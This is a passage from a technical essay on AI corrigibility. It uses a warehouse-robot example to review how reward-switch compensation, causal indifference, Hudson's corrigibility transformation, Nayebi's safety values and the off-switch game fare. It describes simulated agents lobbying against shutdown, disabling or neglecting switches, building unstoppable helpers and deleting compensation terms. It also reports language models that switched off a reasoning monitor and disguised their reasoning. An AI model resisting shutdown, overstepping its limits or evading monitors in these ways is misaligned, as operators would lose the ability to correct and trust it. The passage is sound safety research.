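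Each payment also depends on what the other agents would have done without the flip. Suppose two robots load parcels together at either of two docks. Each earns 1 per step if both are at dock A, 0.6 if both are at dock B, and nothing if they are at different docks. Working together at either dock is an equilibrium, because neither robot gains by moving alone. If the operator halts one robot and pays it 0.2 per step for standing still, its loss is 8 if the pair would have worked at dock A and 4 if they would have worked at dock B.

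Once the robots have settled on a dock, the program can assume they would have stayed there without a flip. Before then, the rules of the game don't determine the right compensation. If the program assumes dock A when the robots would have chosen B, it gives the robot 4 too much, which creates an incentive of 3.6 to seek the flip. The opposite mistake creates an equal incentive to prevent it.

Even exact compensation leaves a problem that doesn't arise with one agent. After the flip, the carrier's new reward function makes it prefer to stand still, but the packer still earns 1 for every step the carrier works. The packer has already received 10 in compensation, and would now gain by covering the carrier's sensor so that the carrier goes back to work. If the program compensates the packer whenever the panel shows a flip, the packer's best outcome is a flip that the carrier never notices. The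 packer then receives 10 for a loss that doesn't happen and another 10 from the carrier's work, so arranging such a flip is worth 9.

The program could avoid this by giving no compensation when the carrier hasn't seen the switch, but it would need access to the carrier's observations. A simpler remedy is to give the packer other work while the carrier is halted. If that work also earned 1 per step, the packer would need no compensation, because it would earn the same whether or not the carrier stood still.

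### A proof and a simulated factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) gives the most detailed construction for one agent. The agent runs a car factory and can build ten cars per step, either petrol or electric. At first it gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the public presses a button to end petrol production, the reward for each petrol car becomes −2. By default the press comes after the sixth step, but the agent can build one car fewer and use the difference to lobby for an earlier or later press.

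Without compensation, the simulated agent lobbied to delay the button press at every level of lobbying power above zero. When each lobbying action delayed the press by two steps, the button was never pressed during the factory's 25-step life. With compensation, the agent didn't lobby at any level tested, and it switched to electric cars as soon as the button was pressed.

Holtman's compensating reward is the old value minus the new one, calculated from the agent's situation just after the press. Soares and colleagues had analyzed a version that calculates the adjustment earlier, from the agent's previous action, assuming that no press will happen. They found that this version rewards an agent for "managing the news".

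In one example, an agent gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin has an expected reward of 5. But the agent can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10.

Holtman's later calculation avoids the false gain. If the coin has already landed tails, the agent would have got nothing without the press either, so its compensation leaves out the 10 for heads. Holtman simulated a gamble that either doubles one step's production or loses it, with an arm that presses the button on a loss. An agent with a version of the earlier formula gambled at every chance of winning from 30% to 70%. An agent with the later calculation gambled only when that chance was at least 50%, but it still ignored that losing would press the button.

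Holtman proves that, before the press, the compensated agent acts exactly as if it had only the old reward function, and afterwards exactly as if it had only the new one. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The agent's best actions always leave its reward function intact, so nothing can force or bribe it to accept a change.
- Each reward function gives an outcome the same score whichever reward function the agent contains.
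- The rest of the world responds in the same way whichever reward function the agent contains.

The last assumption led Holtman to a problem called virtual self-sabotage. The program calculates the new value for a hypothetical agent that has only the new reward function. The real agent could build a device that detects this difference and hinders only the hypothetical agent. This lowers the value that the formula subtracts, which raises the compensation. Some simulated agents built such a device and lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman's improved formula makes the hypothetical agent look the same as the real one, and its proof needs only an assumption about preserving the reward function. In a group of robots, a neighbour that could read the carrier's code might do the same thing as the device.

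Holtman's model can include other agents as part of an agent's environment, but the proof doesn't show that those other agents are indifferent to that agent's button. If every agent has a compensation scheme, each one's environment depends on how the others behave, so it is again unclear which equilibrium they would have reached without a flip.

The payment also doesn't cancel reasons the old reward function gives an agent to press or disable the button. This matters when the packer leaves as soon as it sees the carrier's switch turn on. Holtman's formula is based on a hypothetical carrier that keeps working after the press, with the switch visibly on. That carrier would bring parcels to an empty station and earn nothing, so the payment is 0 − 2 = −2. The real carrier's total after the flip is then 0, and it gains 9 by preventing the flip. To fix this, the program has to calculate the old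 value as though the switch were still off and the packer had stayed.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends the construction to repeated changes, making it the closest published design to a reward switch. People can upload a new reward function through a terminal at any time. At each upload, the agent receives its value under the previous function minus its value under the new one. Holtman proves that the agent always chooses the action that would be best if its current reward function were permanent. This leaves people in control even when they are wrong. For example, the agent wouldn't interfere if they changed their minds and brought petrol cars back.

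The simulated agents could predict their small worlds perfectly, so they had nothing to learn. The simulations therefore show what the compensation does when the program has every value, but they don't test whether a trained robot could estimate those values well enough.

### Routing around the switch

An indifferent agent will give up nothing to avoid a flip or to stay within the operator's reach. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an agent's unwillingness to give anything up to stay within reach can defeat a shutdown button. CIRL is a framework in which an AI system tries to learn what a person values. In Carey's games, the system has a 10% chance of containing a faulty reward function, and in half of those cases it causes a loss of 50 unless someone stops it. The person's average loss is therefore 2.5, while the best result available in the basic game is 2,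 so the system isn't worth running without a working button.

Programmers hard-code an agent to obey a shutdown instruction, but only in certain "button states". When it shuts down, they compensate it with the reward it would have expected from that state onwards, so an agent already in a button state loses nothing by shutting down. But the compensation doesn't cover what the agent could have gained by going to a different state instead.

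In one game, the faulty system loses a little reward if it avoids the button state, so it enters and the person can stop it. In another, it gains a little reward by avoiding the button state, so it stays away, and no instructions from the person can make the average result positive. Carey considers a small gain just as realistic as a small loss, because a system might find another use for the button's materials or computing power.

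The same thing can happen in the warehouse. Suppose the operator's signal doesn't reach a far aisle, where the carrier can earn 1.01 per step. Its future reward there is worth 10.1, compared with 10 in the aisle where the operator can halt and compensate it, so it goes to the far aisle. A carrier trained with ordinary Q-learning would have given up 0.3 per step to work beyond the signal's reach. Compensation removes that strong preference, but a tiny difference in reward can still decide where the carrier works.

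Carey considers two ways to change the amount of compensation. A very large reward for shutting down makes the system shut down even when it is working properly, so it produces nothing. Compensation that also accounts for the system's best way of circumventing the button could make it exactly indifferent between its options, but then the formula no longer determines what it will do. A rule to obey the person whenever two options tie would apply in every button state and wherever the system could change the chance of a shutdown, so there would be little point in giving the system any autonomy.

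Designers can make such detours rarer by extending the signal to every aisle, but they would still depend on the program's estimates of value, which are likely to be wrong in the very cases where someone needs the button. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify and works despite errors elsewhere in the system. The system should also have a small incentive to keep that module.

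### A switch that decays

Suppose the wire to the carrier's switch is fraying and a repair would take one step of work. The compensated carrier gets a reward of 10 whether or not the switch works, so it would gain nothing from the repair and lose a reward of 1. It might even use the wire for spare parts. Armstrong acknowledges this problem and says designers must combine indifference with "more active measures". If the program also compensates the packer and the rival carriers correctly, they have no reason to repair the wire either.

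Holtman's first answer is to make the agent lose something by interfering with the button. In the car factory, the agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it would reduce that step's production by 1%, was indifferent if production would stay the same, and interfered if production would rise by 1%. A switch in a solid housing should therefore be safe from deliberate damage by an agent that has nothing to gain by breaking in, but the housing does not prevent ordinary wear.

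Holtman also suggests reversing the signal. A control centre regularly sends the agent a signed message that allows it to continue, and the agent treats silence as a press of the button. A broken link then halts the robot, which loses work but doesn't put the robot beyond the operator's control. The carrier still has no reason to repair the link, since it receives its compensation when the messages stop.

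The payment scheme can also disappear over time because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, an agent that deleted the payment from its reward function would expect neither to gain nor to lose. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full new value, so that the agent expects to gain a little by keeping the payment. If the program subtracts 99% of it, the carrier receives 10 − 0.99 × 2 = 8.02. The carrier then has a reason to preserve the scheme, but also an incentive worth 0.018 to seek a flip.

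Holtman argues that a capable agent will protect its whole reward function, because a later version with different goals would serve its present goals less well. But the simulated agent deleted its payment term when doing so gained it six extra petrol cars, and then lobbied against the button press. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the number of extra cars needed to induce the deletion to 5,006. Holtman warns that a penalty this large could make an agent devote a lot of resources to protection from giant meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatened to alter its reward function.

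### A helper without a switch

A compensated agent also has no reason to ensure that the operator can stop the machines it builds. Soares and colleagues prove that it will accept any loss under its new reward function in exchange for even the smallest gain under its old one.

Suppose the carrier can build a helper that ignores the switch. While the switch is off, the helper raises the value of the carrier's future from 10 to 10.1. After a flip, the helper keeps filling the aisles with crates, which the carrier's new reward function penalizes so heavily that the carrier's future is worth −48 instead of 2. The payment becomes 10.1 − (−48) = 58.1, which brings the carrier back to 10.1. The carrier is therefore 0.1 better off with the helper than without it, whether or not the flip happens, because the payment makes up for all the damage the helper does.

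One of Holtman's remedies is to pay only 90% of the difference. After a flip the carrier then stands at

$$0.9\,V_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,V_{\text{new}}$$

This is 9.2 without the helper and about 4.3 with it. The carrier will reject the helper if the chance of a flip at the next step is more than about 2%. But the carrier now also loses 0.8 in an ordinary flip, so preventing one is worth 0.72 to it. In Holtman's simulation, the agent with this partial compensation built a helper that people could stop, but it also lobbied a little.

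Another remedy keeps the full compensation and adds a large penalty whenever the agent could no longer do at least moderately well under its new reward function. Without the penalty, the simulated agent was indifferent between a helper it could stop and an equally expensive one it couldn't, but with the penalty it preferred the one it could stop. The penalty covers only harms that the new reward function measures. The factory's new function counts finished petrol cars, so the agent could still build an unstoppable helper that makes only petrol engines.

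For helpers like this, Holtman suggests that society could make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* also expects advanced agents to want helpers they can control, because they will often need to give them new tasks. This is plausible but isn't part of the proof. Even if it is true, a helper that obeys the carrier may not stop when the operator wants it to. Holtman's paper on repeated updates still lists helpers without a stop button as a concern.

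In a group, a helper's reward may also depend on every agent's switch. If the helper, like the packer, earns reward only while the carrier works, it has the same reason to guard the carrier's switch, so the program has to compensate it too.

### No preparation for the next task

A compensated agent, like one that uses the fixed-setting rule, doesn't prepare for a flip, even if it knows exactly when the flip will come. Armstrong proves this for an agent that can do either something useful now or something slightly more useful after its goals have changed. The agent waits for the better opportunity, then doesn't take it because its goals have changed.

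Holtman's simulated agent spent its last step before the press improving a petrol assembly line that it never used. In another run, it could have kept its ability to build electric cars by making one fewer car, but it didn't, and it produced nothing once that ability was gone. By the same reasoning, the carrier might remove the arm it needs for clearing aisles to shed weight and deliver parcels faster.

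Armstrong replies that indifference requires this behaviour, but accepts that it may be undesirable. If an agent prepared for its next task, the prospect of a flip would influence what it does now, which the compensation is meant to prevent. Holtman likewise accepts less efficient investment for the sake of safety.

The penalty for losing too much ability under the new reward function helps with the worst cases. With it, the simulated agent gave up one car to keep its ability to build electric ones. But the penalty requires only a minimum level of ability, so it would stop the carrier from discarding its arm but wouldn't make the carrier slow down before a flip.

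An operator who knows that a change is coming could instead use another switch to tell the robots to prepare. That switch would activate a reward function that rewards the carrier for slowing down and fetching its tools, and she would flip the main switch once the carrier was ready. The program would have to compensate every affected robot for both flips. This restores some of the preparation that indifference removes, but it can't help in an emergency she doesn't foresee.

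## Agents that keep the switch working

A compensated agent gains nothing by repairing a damaged switch, and it will build a helper that ignores the switch if the helper improves its task performance even slightly. To make agents keep the switch working, researchers have proposed making the agent plan for every position of the switch, rewarding it for accepting changes it could have refused, or giving the switch priority over the task. The published proofs cover only one agent and any helpers it builds, so any claim about a group of robots is inferred from the formulas.

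### What counts as control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define what a shutdown switch should achieve. In their model, an agent acts, a human decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the agent decides whether to obey. Control then depends on three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the human asks for shutdown, the agent and all its helpers stop.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, stopping would be better than continuing.
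- **Caution:** stopping the agent leaves the human, on average, no worse off than a neutral baseline.

Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it obeys, keeps the human vigilant and is cautious. They prove that, on average, such an agent leaves the human no worse off than the baseline. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution means that stopping is acceptable.

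The caution requirement keeps a carrier from making itself dangerous to stop. Without it, a carrier could wedge itself under a leaning shelf, so that even an attentive operator wouldn't dare to halt it. A carrier fails the obedience requirement if a frayed wire keeps the operator's request from reaching it, because it doesn't stop when asked.

The definitions also distinguish obeying a person from guessing what she wants. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she really wanted and does the opposite of what she said. This works well for her until she wants the chatbot to obey her. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent stays under control through such changes of mind exactly when it is obedient and keeps the human vigilant, provided the change doesn't make her less vigilant.

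A robot in a group can't meet these conditions alone. If the packer stacked crates where they hid the carrier, the operator would miss the carrier's mistakes even if the carrier behaved openly. Caution also has to hold for every combination of robots she might halt, because two robots carrying a shelf may be safe to stop together but dangerous to stop one at a time.

### Planning for both positions of the switch

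Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has the agent score each plan twice, once with the switch off and once with it on. The agent chooses the plan with the highest total:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{off}} \mid do(\text{off})] + \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{on}} \mid do(\text{on})]$$

Here "do" means someone outside the system sets the switch, whatever the agent did beforehand. R_off is the ordinary task reward. In the version Carey and Everitt analyse, R_on is −k if the agent or any helper keeps running after a request to stop, and 0 otherwise.

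Suppose the wire to the carrier's switch will fail at the next step unless the carrier spends this step repairing it. If the carrier ignores the wire, it scores 10 with the switch off and −k with the switch on, because the signal never arrives. If it repairs the wire, it scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 with the switch off and 0 with the switch on. It therefore repairs the wire if k is above 1.

The same calculation deals with two other failures of compensation. If a helper ignores the switch and raises the value of the carrier's future to 10.1, the total is now 10.1 − k, so the carrier rejects the helper if k is above 0.1. For the same reason, the carrier won't move to an aisle that the signal can't reach, even if it would earn 1.01 per step there.

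The probability of a flip doesn't appear in the formula, so the carrier gains nothing by talking the operator out of a flip. But it will repair the wire even if she uses the switch only once a year. It also prepares for its next task. If removing its aisle-clearing arm would add 0.5 to its reward for deliveries but subtract 1 from its reward for clearing aisles, it keeps the arm.

That can be wasteful when flips are rare. A designer could give the "on" case less weight, but the carrier would then do less to prepare for it.

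Whether the carrier maintains the wire also depends on where in the chain of events the designer applies "do". If the formula sets the operator's decision, the carrier has a reason to maintain the wire, because the wire comes after that decision. If the formula sets the signal at the carrier's sensor, the carrier plans as though the signal always arrives, so it has no reason to maintain the wire.

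Carey and Everitt prove that, for some k, causal indifference produces a shutdown-instructable agent, assuming that some obedient policy exists and that, once k is large enough, the best policies under the formula are cautious and keep the human vigilant. The second assumption already includes much of what a designer would want to prove, so the theorem mainly adds obedience. Utility indifference needs stronger assumptions, including that the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier.

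The weak point is vigilance, because an indifferent agent has no reason to tell the operator about problems, although it also has no reason to deceive her. For example, a carrier that keeps scraping a gas pipe would maintain its switch but would not tell her about the pipe.

With several robots, causal indifference can give one robot a reason to break another's switch. Suppose the packer's formula adds the value of its future from the next step with the carrier's switch off to the value with the switch on. The packer's future is worth 9 if the switch is off and nothing if it is on, so the total is 9. If the packer cuts the wire, the carrier keeps working in both cases and the total is 18. The packer therefore gains by preventing the carrier from obeying the operator's decision, even though it is indifferent to the decision itself.

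To prevent this, the designer must also penalize the packer when the carrier ignores its switch. A penalty above 9 stops the packer from cutting the wire. If the wire is about to fail and the packer would lose a step of work by fixing it, the penalty must exceed 10 for the packer to fix it. The penalty should depend on whether the carrier responds to its signal, since otherwise the packer could avoid the penalty by pinning the carrier against a wall.

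Every robot needs such a penalty for every switch it could affect. With ten switches, the formula also has 1,024 cases instead of the two it has with one switch, though a program could train on a sample of them.

### Paying the agent as though it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, begins by letting the agent refuse changes to its goal at no cost. Each action a has two versions, a₀, which refuses any change that arrives during that step, and a₁, which accepts it. The agent's reward is then

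$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q(s,a_0) + \delta\,\mathbb{1}[i=1]$$

Q(s, a₀) is the return the agent could expect under its original goal if it took action a and refused any change. The agent receives this amount whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts. The new goal has a discount factor of zero, so the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, but Q already includes the long-term consequences.

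With δ = 0.1, the carrier's options are worth:

| | Refuse changes | Accept changes |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 10.1 |
| Spend the step disabling the switch | 9 | 9.1 |
| Spend the step repairing the switch | 9 | 9.1 |

The carrier does its work and accepts changes to its goal. It has no reason to disable the switch, because it could have protected its goal by refusing changes, without penalty. It also has no reason to provoke a flip, because it receives the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one happens.

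For a single agent, Q(s, a₀) is the value the fixed-setting rule would estimate, because an agent that refuses every flip keeps its present setting. Here, however, the agent can actually refuse, so the training program can test the estimate against experience.

In *Corrigibility Transformation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible as long as the original goal attaches no value to the agent's keeping that goal. Here, corrigible means that the agent's best actions would be the same if changes sent through the approved channel had no effect. Hudson also claims no loss of performance. The proof covers the time before the first request for a change, and it assumes that the rest of the world responds to the agent's actions, not to its goal. That assumption may fail if neighbours can see the switch, because they can then react to its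 setting.

The last row of the table shows a gap in the method. An agent that imagines refusing every change has no use for a working switch, so the carrier won't repair the wire, and would take it if it were useful as a spare part. Hudson acknowledges a related problem: the method doesn't discourage an agent from blocking changes in ways that lose it no reward. He advises designing the channel so that disrupting it loses the agent at least a little reward.

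A larger bonus wouldn't help, because the agent ignores future bonuses and can already collect the present one. The designer would have to include maintenance in the original goal. If that goal gave a reward of 1.5 for repairing a frayed wire, the repair would be worth 10.5 before the bonus, and the carrier would do it. But the carrier might then fray the wire to earn the reward for repairing it again.

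In an extended version of the method, an agent can refuse changes on behalf of every helper it creates. It receives a penalty for creating a helper that resists correction, and the penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain from that helper. Hudson proves that this version passes corrigibility on to the helpers, but the proof assumes that designers already know which actions create resistant ones.

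### Tests on grids and language models

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent crossed a grid to reach a target worth 32 units of reward. Its route included two tiles that each had a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal. The agent was supposed to accept signals from one tile, the approved channel, and use a button to disable the other. A second button disabled the approved tile.

With both tiles active, agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in 89.06% of 64 runs, close to the maximum possible given the signal's 90% chance of occurring. No other method tested reached 10%, even one that gave a reward of 128 for accepting. When only the approved tile was active, agents that could not refuse shutdown had learned to prevent it instead, pressing the button that disabled the switch in about 80% of runs.

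The second experiment is closer to a reward switch. An agent earned 1 for each piece of fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. Agents trained with the transformation accepted the update in 95% to 98% of tests, depending on how much fruit there was. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce. Agents that could not refuse the update mostly avoided the supervised fruit, picking an average of 0.33 pieces where fruit was plentiful, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents.

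Hudson also tested three language models on 64 programming tasks that could be completed only by cheating. The prompts told the models to cheat, and a second model monitored their reasoning. When the models could switch off the monitor, they did so in 87.5%, 32.8% and 100% of tasks. When a prompt asked them to act as though they would switch it off, but not to do it, the rates fell to 3.1%, 0% and 0%. With this prompt, one model tried to disguise its reasoning in 0.2% of cases, down from 46.6%.

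The language-model result is weak evidence for the method. The new prompt told the models to leave the monitor on, and it also dropped an earlier instruction not to get caught. Nobody trained these models with the transformed reward. The grid experiments did test this kind of training, but with one agent and a switch that never wore out.

One objection is that the method doesn't suit policy-gradient algorithms, which are commonly used to train language models. These algorithms directly make rewarded actions more likely, and many never estimate a Q-value for each action. The transformation needs those estimates, even for refusals that the agent may almost never make.

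Hudson's method adds a second output to the agent's network to estimate Q. For each state, the program samples several actions, averages their transformed values, and makes the actions with above-average values more likely. The grid experiments used this kind of training. Errors in Q can make the agent worse at its task, but they don't remove its reason to accept changes, because the same estimate applies to accepting and refusing.

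Learning what happens after a refusal is harder. On steps with no request, refusing and accepting have the same result, so the program can learn from either. To learn about steps with a request, it has to let some refusals take effect. Hudson suggests doing so with a small probability, so an operator training robots this way would have a switch that sometimes failed.

In a group, the packer can refuse only flips of its own switch. Its estimate still falls when the operator halts the carrier, so it still gains 9 by blocking that flip. Letting the packer refuse changes to the carrier too would remove this incentive, as the extended version does for an agent and its helpers. But every robot could then veto the operator's changes. If each of ten robots refused at random 1% of the time and the program honoured every refusal, about 10% of flips would fail.

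### Ranking the switch above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts the value of a working switch directly into the agent's objective. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five components:

| Component | Score |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting for human approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down |
| U₂, switch access | Minus any change in the estimated probability that the off-switch works |
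| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in a list of other measures, such as whether the power supply still works |
| U₅, task | The ordinary task reward, between −B and B |

The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease down the table and must satisfy three further conditions:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c|}\,\alpha_5$$

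Here c is the U₄ penalty for an irreversible action. For example, if B = 1 and c = −0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet all three.

Nayebi's first theorem concerns a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, in which the agent can act, wait for approval or shut itself down. Every optimal agent waits, leaves the switch's chance of working unchanged, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps, and it puts all of these ahead of its task. The natural way to adapt this to a reward switch is to let the switch's setting determine the task reward, U₅, and keep the other four components of the agent's utility fixed.

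Making robots wait for approval takes a lot of the operator's time when there are many robots. If ten robots each acted once every ten seconds, the operator would have to approve 60 actions a minute.

U₂ gives the carrier some reason to maintain its switch. With the example weights, if the wire has a 20% chance of failing during this step, ignoring it brings a penalty of 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, which is more than the carrier would lose by spending one step on a repair. But U₂ penalizes any change, including an improvement, so the carrier would lose 7 for repairing a switch that has already failed, because the repair raises the switch's chance of working from 0 to 1. U₂ would avoid this problem if it penalized only decreases. The carrier also has no incentive to report the fault, because U₃ gives the full score for truthfulness to an agent that says nothing.

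Nayebi calls the ranking "lexicographic", which normally means that no amount of a lower objective can outweigh a higher one. But the objective is a weighted sum, and α₂ appears in none of the three extra conditions. If the operator approves an action that makes the switch 10 percentage points less likely to work, U₂ lowers the agent's score by only 0.7. Even if U₄ measured only the same change, the total loss would be 1.2, while the task reward could rise by up to 2. The agent in the single-round game has only one task action to propose, but a warehouse robot could choose among many.

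### How far the guarantees extend

Nayebi also allows for mistakes in what the agent has learned. In a single round, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

$$\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

The two ε terms measure errors in planning and in the learned objective. Each margin Δ is the amount by which the weights satisfy one of the three conditions. The example weights give margins of 1, 5 and 0.5, so a combined error of 0.01 gives a failure probability of at most 3.2%.

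The theorem for many steps is much weaker than it looks, because it can apply only if γ is below 0.1, whatever weights the designer chooses. It requires every margin to exceed 2B_max γ/(1 − γ), where B_max is the largest total score possible in one step. But the third margin is always smaller than α₄, and the conditions on the weights make B_max greater than 4.5α₄. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the warehouse robots, which have γ = 0.9.

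Even with γ below 0.1, the bound increases quickly with the number of steps T, because it multiplies the errors by

$$1 + \frac1\gamma + \frac1{\gamma^2} + \dots + \frac1{\gamma^{T-1}}$$

Over ten steps, this is more than a billion. A separate bound on the gradual loss of human control is no better than 95% over the same ten steps. The theorem's guarantee that the human benefits overall holds only if the task reward is at its maximum at every step and the agent makes no errors.

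Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that runs another program and violates corrigibility only if that program finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible in 1936. The result also applies to a group of agents, because a designer can treat the group as one large program.

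It may still be possible to prove that a particular design is safe. Nayebi was considering agents that an attacker has rewritten, which could be almost anything. Nayebi also proves that, for a limited number of steps, a randomized check can be efficient and need not reveal the agent's code. In practice, any check that relies on sample runs can still miss rare failures. A test of 1,000 runs would have a 99.9% chance of missing a failure that occurs in one run in a million.

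With several robots, U₂ protects only the agent's own switch. A designer could add the neighbours' switches to the measures in U₄, but U₄ is an average, so each switch would count for less. With ten switches, the packer loses only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 by destroying one, less than the 1 it gains from a step in which the carrier keeps working. The third condition would then require α₄ to be above 20 instead of 4. Giving each switch its own term would keep the penalty for destroying it from shrinking as more switches are added.

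### Who repairs a shared switch?

Even if every robot values every switch, each would rather let another robot do the repair. Suppose a robot loses 1 unit of reward by making the repair, and every robot loses 10 if nobody does. If the robots decide independently and use the same strategy, there is an equilibrium in which each sometimes leaves the job to the others. With two robots, each leaves it to the other 10% of the time, so the switch stays broken 1% of the time. With ten, each leaves it to the others 77% of the time, and the switch stays broken about 8% of the time.

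Learning may make this worse, because independent learners that all lose reward when a switch breaks can't tell which robot damaged it.

A simple remedy is to make one robot responsible for each switch and penalize only that robot if the switch fails. That robot shouldn't gain when the switch is broken, so the packer shouldn't be responsible for the carrier's switch. The operator could also test the switches regularly, so that she doesn't depend on the robots to report a fault.

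## Agents that defer because the switch carries information

The agents described so far know what earns them reward, so the designer has to give them a separate reason to leave the switch alone. An agent that is trying to do what its operator wants may not need one if she knows what she wants better than the agent does, because her decision to halt it is then useful information.

With a reward switch, the carrier earns reward for standing still because the switch is on. In the alternative design, the carrier's reward is the true value of its work to the operator, and flipping a switch can't change that value. The carrier doesn't know the value, but the switch's position is evidence about it.

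### Why waiting pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this situation with one robot and one human. The robot has one possible action, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can bypass its off-switch and act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise her utility.

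Suppose the carrier could take a shortcut through a closed aisle. It estimates a 60% chance that this is worth 10 to the operator and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Taking the shortcut is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the carrier waits and the operator always chooses correctly, the carrier takes the shortcut only when it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Even if the carrier estimated a 99% chance that the shortcut was good, waiting would be worth 9.9 and acting without waiting 9.8.

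In general, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The reason is the same as for the rule that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average.

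The result holds only if she has a reason for her choice. If she switched the carrier off at random 30% of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, less than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to a lightning strike. Flipping a reward switch is similar, because it changes what the agent earns without giving it information about whether its work was worth doing. Compensation can make an agent indifferent to a reward switch, but an uncertain agent prefers to have a working switch.

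### How good the human has to be

Real operators make mistakes. If the operator chose wrongly 20% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4 to the carrier. At 40%, it would be worth 2, no better than taking the shortcut without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the car to offer her an off-switch, because the car knows what it should do and she doesn't.

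Their model of a fallible human makes serious mistakes rarer than trivial ones:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

The number β measures how error-prone she is. With β = 1, she allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 3 about 95% of the time. As β approaches zero she stops making mistakes, and as it grows her choices approach coin flips.

Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is then

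$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π′, the slope of π, measures how strongly her choice responds to the action's worth, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choice depends on the action's worth, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that this comparison comes down to a simple threshold. The robot waits exactly when

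$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

When μ is positive, the alternative to waiting is acting, and the gain from waiting is the average of −U/(e^{U/β} + 1). That expression can be split into two factors:

$$\frac{-U}{e^{U/\beta}+1} = e^{-U/2\beta} \times \frac{-U}{e^{U/2\beta}+e^{-U/2\beta}}$$

Multiplying a bell curve by the first factor rescales it and moves its centre down by σ²/2β. The second factor is an odd function, so its average over the shifted curve is zero exactly when that curve is centred on zero, which happens when μ = σ²/2β. When μ is negative, the result is the mirror image, with switching off in place of acting.

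With σ = 1 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.5. A robot that expects its action to be worth 0.48 is just below the threshold, so it waits for the human. Without waiting, a robot that expects 0.6 acts, and one that expects −0.6 switches itself off. Doubling σ raises the threshold to 2, and doubling β lowers it to 0.25.

An agent that learns will therefore tend to defer less over time. If experience reduces σ from 1 to 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Deferring less is reasonable if the agent's beliefs are accurate, because it needs less help. But an agent that is confidently wrong, like the system with a faulty reward function in Carey's games, also stops deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in their model can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch, and that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch,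 consult that source and then decide for itself.

Designers could strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by keeping it more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but this makes it less useful. In a version of the game in which the robot received a noisy measurement of a customer's preferences, its average value to customers was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from excess uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it also had to decide which one to propose.

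### When each side knows something different

The human in the off-switch game knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. In their example, an AI assistant has some code that is supposed to delete files. Only the human knows which version of an operating system her computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays both of them the following:

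| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

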